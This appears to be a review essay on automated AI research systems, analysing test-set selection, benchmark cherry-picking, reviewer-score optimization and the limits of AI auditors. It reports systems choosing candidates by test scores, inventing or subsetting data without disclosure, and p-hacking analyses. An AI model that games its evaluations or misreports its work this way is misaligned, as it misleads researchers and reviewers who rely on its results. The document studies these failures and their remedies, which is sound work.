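The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original condition, but chose it in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test result. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%, though it still most often chose the candidate with the best validation result. The difference may be partly because Agent Laboratory scores each experiment separately, from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist-v2 compares all the candidates at once, which may make a standout test result easier to notice.

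The swapped candidates did badly in training and validation but very well on the test set, which should make a researcher suspect a mistake. The judge in The AI Scientist-v2 promoted them about half the time, so it seems to be a poor safeguard against errors as well as a biased selector.

The experiment doesn't measure how much either system's published results are inflated. In ordinary runs, validation and test results mostly agree, and the same candidate often wins on both. The 200 trials come from 20 projects, so they provide less information than 200 independent trials would. But the rise from 0% to 49% is far too large for this to matter much.

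The most direct remedy is to hide test results from the judge until the system has made its final choice. That would require a change to the software but not a better language model.

### Easy benchmarks and invented data

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the symbol task, from very easy to very hard, and gave them random five-letter names. The systems had to choose four. In one condition, they also saw the best existing result on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. In the other, they saw no results and could not tell from the description which benchmarks were easy.

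The AI Scientist-v2 generated 1,000 research ideas without the existing results and another 1,000 with them. It named benchmarks in 308 ideas from the first set and 350 from the second. Without the results, its benchmark choices were spread fairly evenly across five difficulty groups, with 18.0% in the easiest. That share rose to 47.1% when it had the results.

The instructions asked the systems to justify their choice of benchmarks partly by how well they fitted their algorithm's strengths, which could encourage cherry-picking. But that wording can't explain the shift on its own, because the even spread occurred under the same task. The motive for choosing easy benchmarks isn't obvious either. Systems can expect high accuracy on easy benchmarks, but the existing results they have to beat are also high, so choosing them doesn't make it easier to claim an improvement.

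Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 79.6% when it was shown no existing results. Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time, so this didn't favour easy benchmarks, but the choice wasn't scientific.

Luo and colleagues tested for leaked data by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Random flips can't be predicted, so even a perfect method that hadn't seen the test labels should score only about 80% or 70% on the test set. A system that trained on those labels could score higher. The two systems did 20 runs each, and neither used test data in training.

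Five papers from The AI Scientist-v2 reported higher accuracy than was possible, three of them 100%, because the system had used only part of the supplied data or invented its own. Some of the papers didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory also tested on a subset of the data in one run and on invented data in another, and disclosed neither.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores. The AI Scientist-v2 may have invented datasets for a simpler reason, because the prompt for its first experiment, published in Lu and colleagues' supplement, included the instruction to "create synthetic data if needed". That instruction doesn't explain the failure to disclose the invented datasets.

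The systems passed the leakage test despite failing the swap test because the ceiling catches only systems that train on test labels. Choosing the best of five models on a test set of 10,000 examples raises the result by less than half a point on average, which the ceiling would rarely reveal.

The fourth fault, deliberate misuse of metrics, also didn't appear. Luo and colleagues offered two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then mislabelled some of the test data to lower one version, so a system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report the other.

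Agent Laboratory's choice depended instead on the order of the instructions. When the shape version came first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering of the two. When the colour version came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it substituted measures such as F1 or training loss. These choices are arbitrary, and a reader of the resulting paper could not tell that, but they don't look like attempts to flatter the results.

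### Selection in newer systems

No one appears to have repeated the swap experiment on systems from 2026. *MLReplicate* (2026) retested both audited systems along with four others, but it measured the quality of their output. Agent Laboratory did best of the six, and no paper from The AI Scientist-v2 passed the automated screening.

Newer systems vary in how much they leave to a model's judgement. *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a tree search that ranks its programs mainly by a validation score. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a model chooses which experiment to build on and can first read its code, training curves and output. The model has this discretion because a low score alone doesn't show whether the cause is a bad idea, a bug or too little training.

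A system that keeps the test set out of its search can still overfit to the validation set if it consults it hundreds of times. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions in which systems earn medals. In those experiments, choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This difference shows how often validation scores pick the wrong candidate, and indicates how much better a system could appear by selecting on the test set.

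*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested two remedies: giving the agent strict rules for validation, and having the surrounding software prepare a hidden validation set. The experiments were too small to show whether either helped.

Overfitting may still be milder than these results suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that an agent could in principle tune its models to particular validation examples, and examines what keeps the resulting gap small in ordinary machine learning research.

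Even a clean test can mislead about an idea, because the system tests only one program that implements it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models write many independent programs for each idea, on tasks that involved classifying table rows. They picked the idea whose first five programs did best on average, kept its best program, and used separate data to compare that program with new attempts at the same idea.

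When the model had only a few calls to write each program, the selected program beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points, while fresh programs beat it by 0.10. With a freer coding agent, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A paper that presented the selected program's gain as evidence for the idea would therefore overstate what someone else could expect from implementing it. But the evidence is uneven. Fresh programs that failed to run counted as losses. The gap was only about 0.03 points on a typical task, and a few tasks produced most of the average. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that followed the idea faithfully, removing a single task cut the coding agent's gap from 0.33 to 0.01.

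Newer models sometimes refuse to report selectively, but not reliably. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested agents that carry out statistical analyses. Leading agents declined to choose results selectively in one setting, but in another they p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses, searching among possible analyses for a favourable result. The proposed remedy, selective replay, detects when an agent has reported selectively and corrects the statistics to allow for it, so it doesn't depend on the agent's caution.

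### What an auditor can find without the logs

A reader of the final paper may have little chance of noticing any of these faults. Luo and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model. For each of the four faults, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model received only the paper in one condition, and the paper, code and logs in the other. The logs record each step of the work, including the experiments that the paper left out.

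| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, this auditor did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%. Post-hoc selection is hard to detect from the paper because the discarded experiments appear only in the logs.

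Part of the difference comes from how Luo and colleagues built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. In their example of planted leakage, they describe changing the code and updating the logs to match, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, the auditor that read only the paper had nothing to find. The large gain on leakage therefore shows that a model can spot a planted fault in code, but provides less evidence about how often real faults leave traces in a paper.

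The prompts may also have hurt the auditor's performance. The published prompt for post-hoc selection describes the fault correctly, but its final question is whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. A newer model with a corrected prompt might do better.

Even with the logs, the auditor raised many false alarms. It caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would give about 78 correct warnings and 270 false ones across 1,000 projects. It could help a person decide where to look, but a conference couldn't reject papers based on its warnings alone.

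More recent auditors still miss some of these faults. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI auditors to check claims from three research systems against records of the work. One system's report had dropped a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and for its final evaluation, and all three auditors missed the omission.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every machine-written paper. Their audit covered only two systems, running on models that are now old, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact error rates, because reviewers can't judge a selection that the paper doesn't report. Many developers don't yet release enough to meet it. For 83% of the 24 systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers released code that others can run, and for 67% they stated how many attempts were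 made and how they chose among them, but they released the random seeds or records needed to reconstruct a run for only 38%.

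## What happens statistically when the top-scored paper is chosen

A system can write many papers and keep the ones its reviewer scores highest, even though it doesn't show the reviewer any of the discarded experiments. The quality of the kept papers depends partly on how many candidates the system chose from, how many of them were good, and what kind of errors the reviewer makes.

### Filtering a batch of papers

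Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 32 of them deserve acceptance, the same share ICLR accepted in 2025. On papers from that year, the Automated Reviewer had a false positive rate of 0.52 and a false negative rate of 0.17. At those rates, it would pass about 27 of the 32 good papers and 35 of the 68 bad ones, so 43% of the papers it passed would be good. If only 5 of the 100 papers were good, it would pass about 4 of them and 49 bad ones, so only 8% of the papers it passed would be good.

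Acceptance by a reviewer multiplies the odds that a paper is good by (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate, whatever share of the batch is good. For the Automated Reviewer this is 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6, so odds of 5 to 95 become about 8 to 95. For the human committees at NeurIPS 2021 it is 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8. The two have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but a larger share of the papers the humans accepted from the same batch would be good.

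| Reviewer | False positive rate | False negative rate | Good share of passed papers, if 32 in 100 are good | Good share of passed papers, if 5 in 100 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 43% | 8% |
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 57% | 13% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 65% | 17% |

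The last two rows come from tests in which Lu and colleagues tried other prompts and models, with one review per paper. Telling o4-mini to reject when uncertain cut its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.18, which would matter a great deal in a filter. Lu and colleagues concluded that the instruction brought no meaningful improvement, which is true of balanced accuracy (0.73 with it and 0.72 without). GPT-4o would give the purest output of the four but lose 88% of the good papers, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.54, close to guessing. The figures in its row are very uncertain because its false positive rate has a margin of error of ±0.04.

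Losing good papers may be acceptable when a paper costs $15 to write and an expert needs hours to check it. If 5 papers in 100 are good, an expert would have to read 20 unfiltered papers to find one. The Automated Reviewer would reduce that to about 13, and the stricter prompt to about 7.

All these rates come from human-written papers and may not apply to machine-written ones. A language model can write fluent, well-organized text about a broken experiment, which would raise the false positive rate. Machine-written papers can also have faults that are easy to spot, such as duplicated figures, which would lower that rate. To learn the rates for a particular system, its developers would need people to judge a sample of its papers.

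### Picking the best of several

A developer who needs only one paper can have the system write several and keep the one with the highest score. How much this helps depends on the correlation between score and quality. *Tech Overview* (Jiang and Ng) describes an AI reviewer that rates papers on seven aspects, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments. Jiang and Ng fitted a formula to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to combine the seven ratings into one score. On 147 other submissions, this score had a correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, while the correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.41.

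Suppose that scores and quality are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.4. The highest of 20 scores is then on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The top-scored paper's quality is on average 0.4 × 1.87, or about 0.75, standard deviations above the mean. Its score would put it in the top 3% of the system's papers, but about one time in five it is worse than the system's average paper.

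| Papers written | Winner's score | Winner's quality, correlation 0.4 | Winner's quality, correlation 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 2.14 |

(All values are in standard deviations above the mean.)

The last column is there because 0.4 may be too low. One human reviewer's score is a noisy measure of what a large panel would think. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.41 and their errors are independent, each has a correlation of about 0.64, the square root of 0.41, with the average of an unlimited panel. The AI reviewer's correlation with that average would be 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66. With 20 papers, increasing the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.66 would raise the winner's quality by 0.48 standard deviations, nearly as much as writing 1,000 papers instead of 20.

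Papers from one system probably differ less in quality than conference submissions do. If the standard deviation of their quality is half as large and the reviewer's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.4 between score and quality falls to about 0.21, because errors account for more of the difference between scores.

The gap between the winner's score and its quality is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, *The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006), and it appears even if no single estimate is biased. A table in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows its size for a choice between three options. If the options are equally good, the winner's true value is on average 0.85 standard deviations below its estimate. The shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three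 apart. The curse is therefore worst when the candidates are nearly equal, as several write-ups of the same experiment may be.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. Suppose a system's papers average 4 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 will score about 5.9, close to a weak accept. If each score is quality plus independent error, and scores correlate with quality at 0.4, then differences in quality account for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in scores. The winner's expected lead in quality is therefore only 16% of its lead in score, which puts its expected quality at about 4.3. The correction moves every score towards the average by the same proportion, so the same paper still wins, but the developers can claim less quality for it.

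### Bias that repeated reviews leave in place

Averaging reviews by the same model reduces only their random error, so its value for selection depends on how much of the error is random. A paper's score *S* is the sum of three parts:

*S* = *Q* + *B* + *N*

where *Q* is the paper's quality, *B* is the bias that recurs whenever this reviewer reads this paper, and *N* is noise that changes from one review to the next. A liking for confident prose belongs to *B*, and so does an inability to detect bugs in the code. General leniency is also part of *B*, but it raises all scores equally, so it affects a filter with a fixed threshold and not the choice of the best paper. When picking a winner, only bias that differs between papers matters.

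If the three parts are independent, the correlation between quality and the average score from *k* reviews is

σ<sub>Q</sub> / √(σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + σ<sub>N</sub>²/*k*)

where each σ is a standard deviation. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, quality accounts for 0.16 of the variance in scores and error for the other 0.84. The benefit of more reviews depends on how that 0.84 divides between bias and noise.

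| Reviews per paper | Quality of best of 20, if all error is noise | Quality of best of 20, if bias is 0.60 and noise 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.87 | 0.86 |

Five reviews nearly double the benefit of selection if all the error is noise. If most of the error is bias, they increase the benefit by about a tenth, and no number of further reviews can increase it much more.

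The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from one model with identical prompts, so they differ only by chance. When Lu and colleagues compared one review with five reviews and a meta-review, the false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.42 and the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.09. Both changes are within the margins of error. These results are consistent with the reviewer repeating most of its mistakes across runs, especially accepting weak papers, but the test was too small to establish this.

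### When stronger selection stops helping

In the examples so far, writing more papers always improves the winner, though by less and less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Expected quality then always rises with the score, at a rate proportional to quality's share of the score's variance.

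A few very large errors can change this. Suppose that 2% of a system's papers contain a bug that produces a spectacular false result, and that this adds four standard deviations to the score. The winner then has the bug about 10% of the time in a batch of 5 papers, about a third of the time in a batch of 20, and about 84% of the time in a batch of 100. The reviewer is no less accurate in the larger batches, but they are more likely to contain a paper with the bug. The reviewer's average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, since the bug inflates only one score in 50.

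In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze the general case, in which a score is quality plus independent error and the required score rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality falls back to the average across all papers before selection, because very high scores are then almost always due to a huge error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

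Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the extreme case, and reviewers' scores stop at 10. But a bounded score can still contain an error large enough to rank the paper with the bug above the sound ones. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about language models as judges, though neither model reviewed papers. The assumption that a score's error is independent of the paper's quality may also fail, since a bug that inflates a result also makes the paper worse.

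A reviewer can also pass every ordinary test of accuracy and still mislead a system that selects papers by its scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a prediction model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomized data, and uses it to choose a treatment. The predicted outcome of the chosen treatment is comparable to the best achievable one, but the true outcome is zero. The model's errors are concentrated where its predictions are highest, so choosing the treatment with the best prediction selects those errors. Similarly, a reviewer that does well on a random sample of conference papers may still be wrong about the few it scores highest.

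How many answers a judge can choose among before the quality of its top pick falls is partly an empirical question. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's score as the "gold" measure of quality and trained smaller models, the judges, to imitate it. They generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and picked the one a judge scored highest. As the number of answers *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. It followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) and α and β depend on the judge, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger judges and judges trained on more data led to higher gold scores.

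Because *d* grows slowly with the number of candidates, choosing among a few dozen papers is mild selection. For 20 candidates, *d* is about 1.4, and doubling it would take nearly 10,000 candidates. No one has measured α and β for a paper reviewer, but if a reviewer behaves at all like these reward models, picking the best of 20 papers should usually help.

The judge's training data also limits how much selection can achieve, so writing more papers can't make up for a reviewer trained on too little data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. The best gold score reachable with a judge grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, the 500-fold increase in data raises the limit by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the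 smallest judge's results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

All of this assumes the generator doesn't adapt to the judge. Selection can only pick from biases already in a batch, while revising papers in response to reviews or training on scores can raise *B* in every paper. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of over-optimization with a larger generator as with a smaller one, but they tested only two sizes. They warned that their results might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the judge. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they used, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems.

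### Rising scores in the *Nature* paper

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer's scores as evidence of progress. Papers scored higher when The AI Scientist ran on newer language models and when it searched through more experiments. The first trend has an R² of 0.517, so a straight line based on the models' release dates explains about half of the variation in scores. Each point on the graph is the average score of six papers from the template-free version or three from the template-based one.

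These scores are averages over papers that the system wrote, so the optimizer's curse doesn't inflate them as it does the best score out of 20. Averaging over enough papers removes most of the noise but not the bias. If the bias changes from one language model to the next, the slope of the scores across models is the slope of quality plus the slope of bias.

Suppose the average score rises by two points between an old model and a new one. Quality may have risen by two points, or by only one, with smoother writing and more confident claims adding the other. The graph, R² and statistical significance would be the same in both cases. Bias could also shrink. If newer models' papers described more of their limitations and lost points for it, the scores would understate the improvement. The reviewer's validation on human-written papers can't distinguish these cases because it didn't measure how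 bias varies with the model that writes the paper.

Quality probably rose somewhat. Lu and colleagues inspected papers that the template-based system had written with four models and found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers and GPT-4o the second best, in line with the scores. Some differences, such as GPT-4o's trouble producing files that would compile into a paper, are hard to attribute to bias. But this was an informal check by the system's developers, and it supports the order of the models more than the size of the gaps between them.

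The search trend is more doubtful because the search favours good results and clear plots, which the reviewer is also likely to score highly. A longer search could therefore raise the bias along with the quality.

The error bars on this trend are also too narrow. Lu and colleagues calculated them as if the 30 reviews at each search budget covered 30 different papers, but there were only six. Repeated reviews of one paper provide little information about how another paper would score. If most of the variation lies between papers, the correct error bars would be up to √5 (about 2.2) times as wide. The budgets also share three ideas and overlapping sets of experiments, so the four points are not independent confirmations of the trend.

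Experts could settle what the model trend means by rating papers from older and newer models, with access to the code but without knowing which model wrote each paper. If the gap between the Automated Reviewer's score and the experts' rating stays the same from older to newer models, the rise in scores reflects a real rise in quality as the experts judge it. If the gap widens, some of the rise is bias. Assuming the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers, detecting a one-point change in the average gap with 80% probability would take about 35 papers from each group, several times as many as each point on the graph represents.

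Experts may also be swayed by good writing, so someone should rerun the code and check whether each paper's main result holds. The most useful check on the search trend would be to run each final program on data not used in the search. If programs from longer searches still do better on that data, the search is finding better methods and not only luckier results.

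## Revising papers and training writers on reviewer feedback

Unlike selection, which leaves papers unchanged, revision and training let a system add whatever the reviewer rewards. Experiments from 2026 suggest that revision leads to real new work, but that it raises scores more with the reviewer that gave the feedback than with one that did not.

### One round of revision

*AppliedScientist* sets out the procedure in the most detail. It starts from 30 human-written ICLR papers with public code, of which 25 were rejected and 5 were borderline acceptances. One AI agent, called the scientist, revises the paper, and a separate AI reviewer judges the result. Each round has five steps:

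1. The scientist receives the latest manuscript and code, the latest review and everything from earlier rounds. The review lists strengths, numbered weaknesses and suggestions, and includes the overall score.
2. It works through the weaknesses. Depending on the criticism, it may search the literature, correct the code, compare the method with another one, run an ablation or rewrite a section.
3. If fixing a weakness would mean replacing the paper's main contribution, the scientist records it as unresolved.
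4. It produces new code, new results and a new manuscript.
5. The reviewer reads only the new manuscript, searches for related work, and writes a fresh review with a new score. That review starts the next round.

After five rounds, *AppliedScientist* reports the result for each paper's best revision.

The reviewer keeps no memory of earlier drafts, so its old scores can't influence new ones, but it also can't detect when a revision drops an inconvenient result. It is instructed not to audit code, so a faulty experiment may satisfy a criticism as well as a sound one.

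The experiment had three conditions. In one, the original human reviews guided the first of five revisions and the AI reviewer guided the rest. In another, the AI reviewer guided all five. In the third, the scientist had the same tools but no reviewer, and each round it got the same prompt to criticize and improve its own manuscript.

### Scores before and after revision

In the condition that began with human reviews, the in-loop reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revisions, a gain of 1.16 points. The average score from the Stanford reviewer built by Jiang and Ng, whose scores the scientist did not receive, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. The number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to all 30 with the in-loop reviewer and from 3 to 19 with the Stanford reviewer.

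Part of the in-loop gain comes from picking the best of five scores. *AppliedScientist* lists every in-loop score for ten papers chosen at random. Their average score was 5.3 before revision, 5.0 after the first round and 5.8 after the fifth, while the average of each paper's best score was 6.6. These papers therefore gained 1.3 points on average at their best revision, but only 0.5 at their last.

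Within a single paper, the five scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were noise, the best of the five would beat the paper's average by about 1.25 points even if the drafts never improved. Some of the variation must reflect real differences between drafts, but the in-loop gain of 1.16 points on its own is weak evidence that the drafts got better.

The held-out gain is better evidence if the in-loop reviewer chose the best revision, because luck in its score would not carry over to the Stanford score. If the gain is instead based on the Stanford reviewer's highest score for each paper, it is inflated in the same way. Among the ten papers, the Stanford score rose for seven, stayed the same for one and fell for two. This fits selection by the in-loop reviewer better, because the highest of five Stanford scores would seldom be lower than the original.

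The scientist improved its papers much less when it worked from the fixed prompt. Starting from an AI review instead of the human ones made little difference to the final score. These comparisons suggest that fresh, specific criticism helps. However, only the in-loop reviewer scored the self-revised papers, and the guided scientist had already read five rounds of that reviewer's feedback. Showing that feedback improved the papers more than self-revision did would require the Stanford reviewer to score both groups.

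Revising only rejected papers is another source of inflation. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which simulated repeated submission to AI reviewers, the average score of 35 rejected human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after one revision, and that of 22 rejected machine-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Rejected papers are more likely than others to have received an unluckily low score, so their average would tend to rise on a second review even without changes.

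Repeated attempts also raise the chance of acceptance. A paper with a 40% chance at each independent review has a 92% chance of passing at least one of five reviews. In the simulation, all the machine-written papers had passed by the third round, while 5% of the human-written ones still hadn't passed after the sixth.

### Rebuttal experiments in ScientistTwo

ScientistTwo writes its own papers and revises them using feedback from ScholarPeer, a group of AI agents that together review each draft and score it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one agent turns the criticisms into a list of extra experiments, a coding agent runs them, and another agent adds the results to the paper. ScholarPeer then scores the new version, and the process repeats until a version reaches 8 or the system runs out of rounds.

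Another agent, acting as area chair, reads the paper and its review and can send the system back to change the method itself. The new method replaces the old one only if its benchmark results are better.

The system produced papers for 86 of the 107 research problems it attempted, at an average cost of $3,765 per problem. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of these papers, and the Stanford reviewer, again held out, accepted 72.1%. Nam and colleagues also report scores by round for 49 papers on problems taken from spotlight papers at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. Spotlights are accepted papers that the conference singles out.

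| Papers | ScholarPeer (in-loop): rating | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford (held-out): rating | Stanford: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| ScientistTwo, one round | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, two rounds | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |
| Human ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 79.7% | 6.1 | 96.9% |

The two reviewers accepted almost the same share of first drafts. After one round of revision guided by ScholarPeer, ScholarPeer accepted 16 more papers and the Stanford reviewer 12 more, so most of the gain transferred. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted another 7, but the Stanford reviewer accepted 2 fewer. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved the papers by any measure other than ScholarPeer's own reviews.

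The ratings are harder to compare because the Stanford reviewer uses a narrower range. Its scores for first drafts had a standard deviation of 0.5, against 2.2 for ScholarPeer. The first round raised the Stanford rating by 0.2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, and the ScholarPeer rating by about 0.8 points. The difference in range does not explain the second round, when the ScholarPeer rating rose by 0.7 points and the Stanford rating fell by 0.1.

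ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's first drafts well below the human spotlight papers the system started from, but rated the final revisions above them. The held-out Stanford reviewer rated ScientistTwo's papers below the spotlights at every stage. A developer who had only ScholarPeer's scores would conclude that the system had overtaken the human papers, which the Stanford scores don't support.

Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers assess 33 papers based on NeurIPS problems. On a five-point scale where 3 meant parity with accepted human papers, ScientistTwo's papers averaged 3.0 overall. They scored highest on baselines and benchmarks, at 3.5, and slightly below parity on the soundness of the method, at 2.9. The reported ratings are encouraging about the finished papers, but they don't isolate the effect of the reviews because they don't compare drafts from before and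 after revision.

### What a second automated reviewer can rule out

If a score also rises under a held-out reviewer, the system has not only learned to exploit biases specific to the reviewer in its loop. *AppliedScientist* concludes from such a rise that its gains reflect genuine quality, but this doesn't follow, because two automated reviewers can share a bias.

To see why, split the bias *B* from the previous section into a part *C* that both reviewers share and a part that each has alone. Leaving out noise, and assuming that the two reviewers use the same scale, the gains from revision are

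In-loop gain = Δ*Q* + Δ*C* + Δ*B*<sub>in</sub>

Held-out gain = Δ*Q* + Δ*C* + Δ*B*<sub>out</sub>

where Δ is the change between the original and the revised paper. Subtracting one gain from the other removes both the change in quality and the change in shared bias. In *AppliedScientist*, the difference is about 0.5 points, which estimates how much of the in-loop gain comes from that reviewer's own tastes and from luck. The other 0.65 points could be entirely quality, or half quality and half something that both reviewers overvalue. No comparison between these two scores can tell which.

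The two reviewers are likely to share a bias because both run on language models and judge the manuscript without rerunning the experiments. Wei and colleagues showed that even eight models from different families give much less independent information than eight people. Across the 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals covered by *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than those of the human reviewers.

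The ten papers from *AppliedScientist* may show the same problem. Human reviewers had given the originals an average of 3.9, while both automated reviewers averaged between 5.3 and 5.4. For three papers, the human average was 2, but the in-loop reviewer gave each a 5 and the Stanford reviewer gave them between 4.3 and 5.6. Some gap is expected because humans had rejected most of these papers, and even an unbiased but noisy reviewer would on average score such papers higher than the humans did. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a human panel would give the revised papers the same scores of 6 and 7.

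The Stanford reviewer may be a poor choice as the only held-out judge. It was the most lenient tool available in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions still deserved rejection. Agents in that study also made poor use of AI reviews.

A reviewer's leniency inflates acceptance rates but not gains in score, because a gain compares two scores from the same reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents review 117 machine-written papers and found that the most lenient agent scored them 2.8 points higher on average than the strictest. These differences applied to all papers, with little sign that agents favoured their own work, so self-preference may not be a large part of the shared bias.

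### New experiments and new wording

The scores can't separate quality from shared bias, so it helps to look at what the revisions changed. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found that rewording a paper without changing its science can raise its AI review scores. In blind comparisons, human readers also preferred the reworded version in 79% of pairs, so part of the rise in scores reflects clearer writing.

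Revision in AppliedScientist and ScientistTwo changed much more than wording. *AppliedScientist* resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, a category that includes missing comparisons and weak evidence as well as unclear writing. In ScientistTwo, Nam and colleagues audited 49 papers by rerunning their code and reproduced the reported results in all of them, so the experiments had been run.

New experiments led one revised paper from AppliedScientist to correct its earlier evaluation. The original paper was about backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains an image model to fail whenever a small patch, called the trigger, appears in the picture. According to the AI review of the revised version, the new experiments found that the trigger also harms the results of a model that has not been attacked, because it covers a tenth of the input. Of a 76.4% loss in image quality, 30.4 percentage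 points came from covering the image and 46.0 from the backdoor.

That is a scientific improvement that rewording could not have produced. But the same revision reported perfect detection of the attack based on only 15 test images. The reviewer noted the small sample and asked for more tests, but still gave the paper 6 out of 10 and accepted it.

In a similar example from ScientistTwo, the review led to a new method for making a language model forget selected training data. The best human method scored 0.705 overall on the benchmark, and ScientistTwo's first method scored 0.897. The area-chair agent judged the first method insufficient, and the method developed in response scored 0.916. The human method remained far better on one component measure, scoring 0.004 against 0.071, where lower is better. The system keeps a new method only when its benchmark results improve, so the reviewer's approval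 isn't enough. However, repeated attempts on the same benchmark can still select lucky results, as choosing experiments by their test scores does.

Fixing the weaknesses that reviewers identify doesn't always raise a paper's scores. Revisions to a graph learning paper in *AppliedScientist* fixed 8 of its 10 execution weaknesses, but the last revision got the same in-loop score as the original, and the Stanford score didn't change either. The paper may have improved in ways the scores didn't reflect, or the fixes may have mattered less than their number suggests.

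Feedback did little for weak ideas, with AppliedScientist resolving only 2 of 18 weaknesses concerning novelty or significance. This is partly because its rules don't allow it to replace a paper's main contribution. The objections also seem to have been mostly sound. Of those remaining in the final review, 14 cited specific earlier work, and a manual check found that all 23 cited papers existed and were relevant. In two cases, however, the reviewer cited an earlier version of the same paper as evidence that the work wasn't new.

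This limits how many rejected papers such a loop can fix. When *AppliedScientist* used a language model to sort the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, execution accounted for 48% of rejections, the idea for 35%, and both for 17%. If the loop gets a paper with a weak idea past an automated reviewer, better evidence for that idea is probably not the only reason.

### Turning scores into training data

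Reviewer feedback can be used to train the model that writes the papers, instead of just revising each paper separately. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built two models to do this in *CycleResearcher*. CycleReviewer scores papers, and CycleResearcher learns to write papers that CycleReviewer scores highly.

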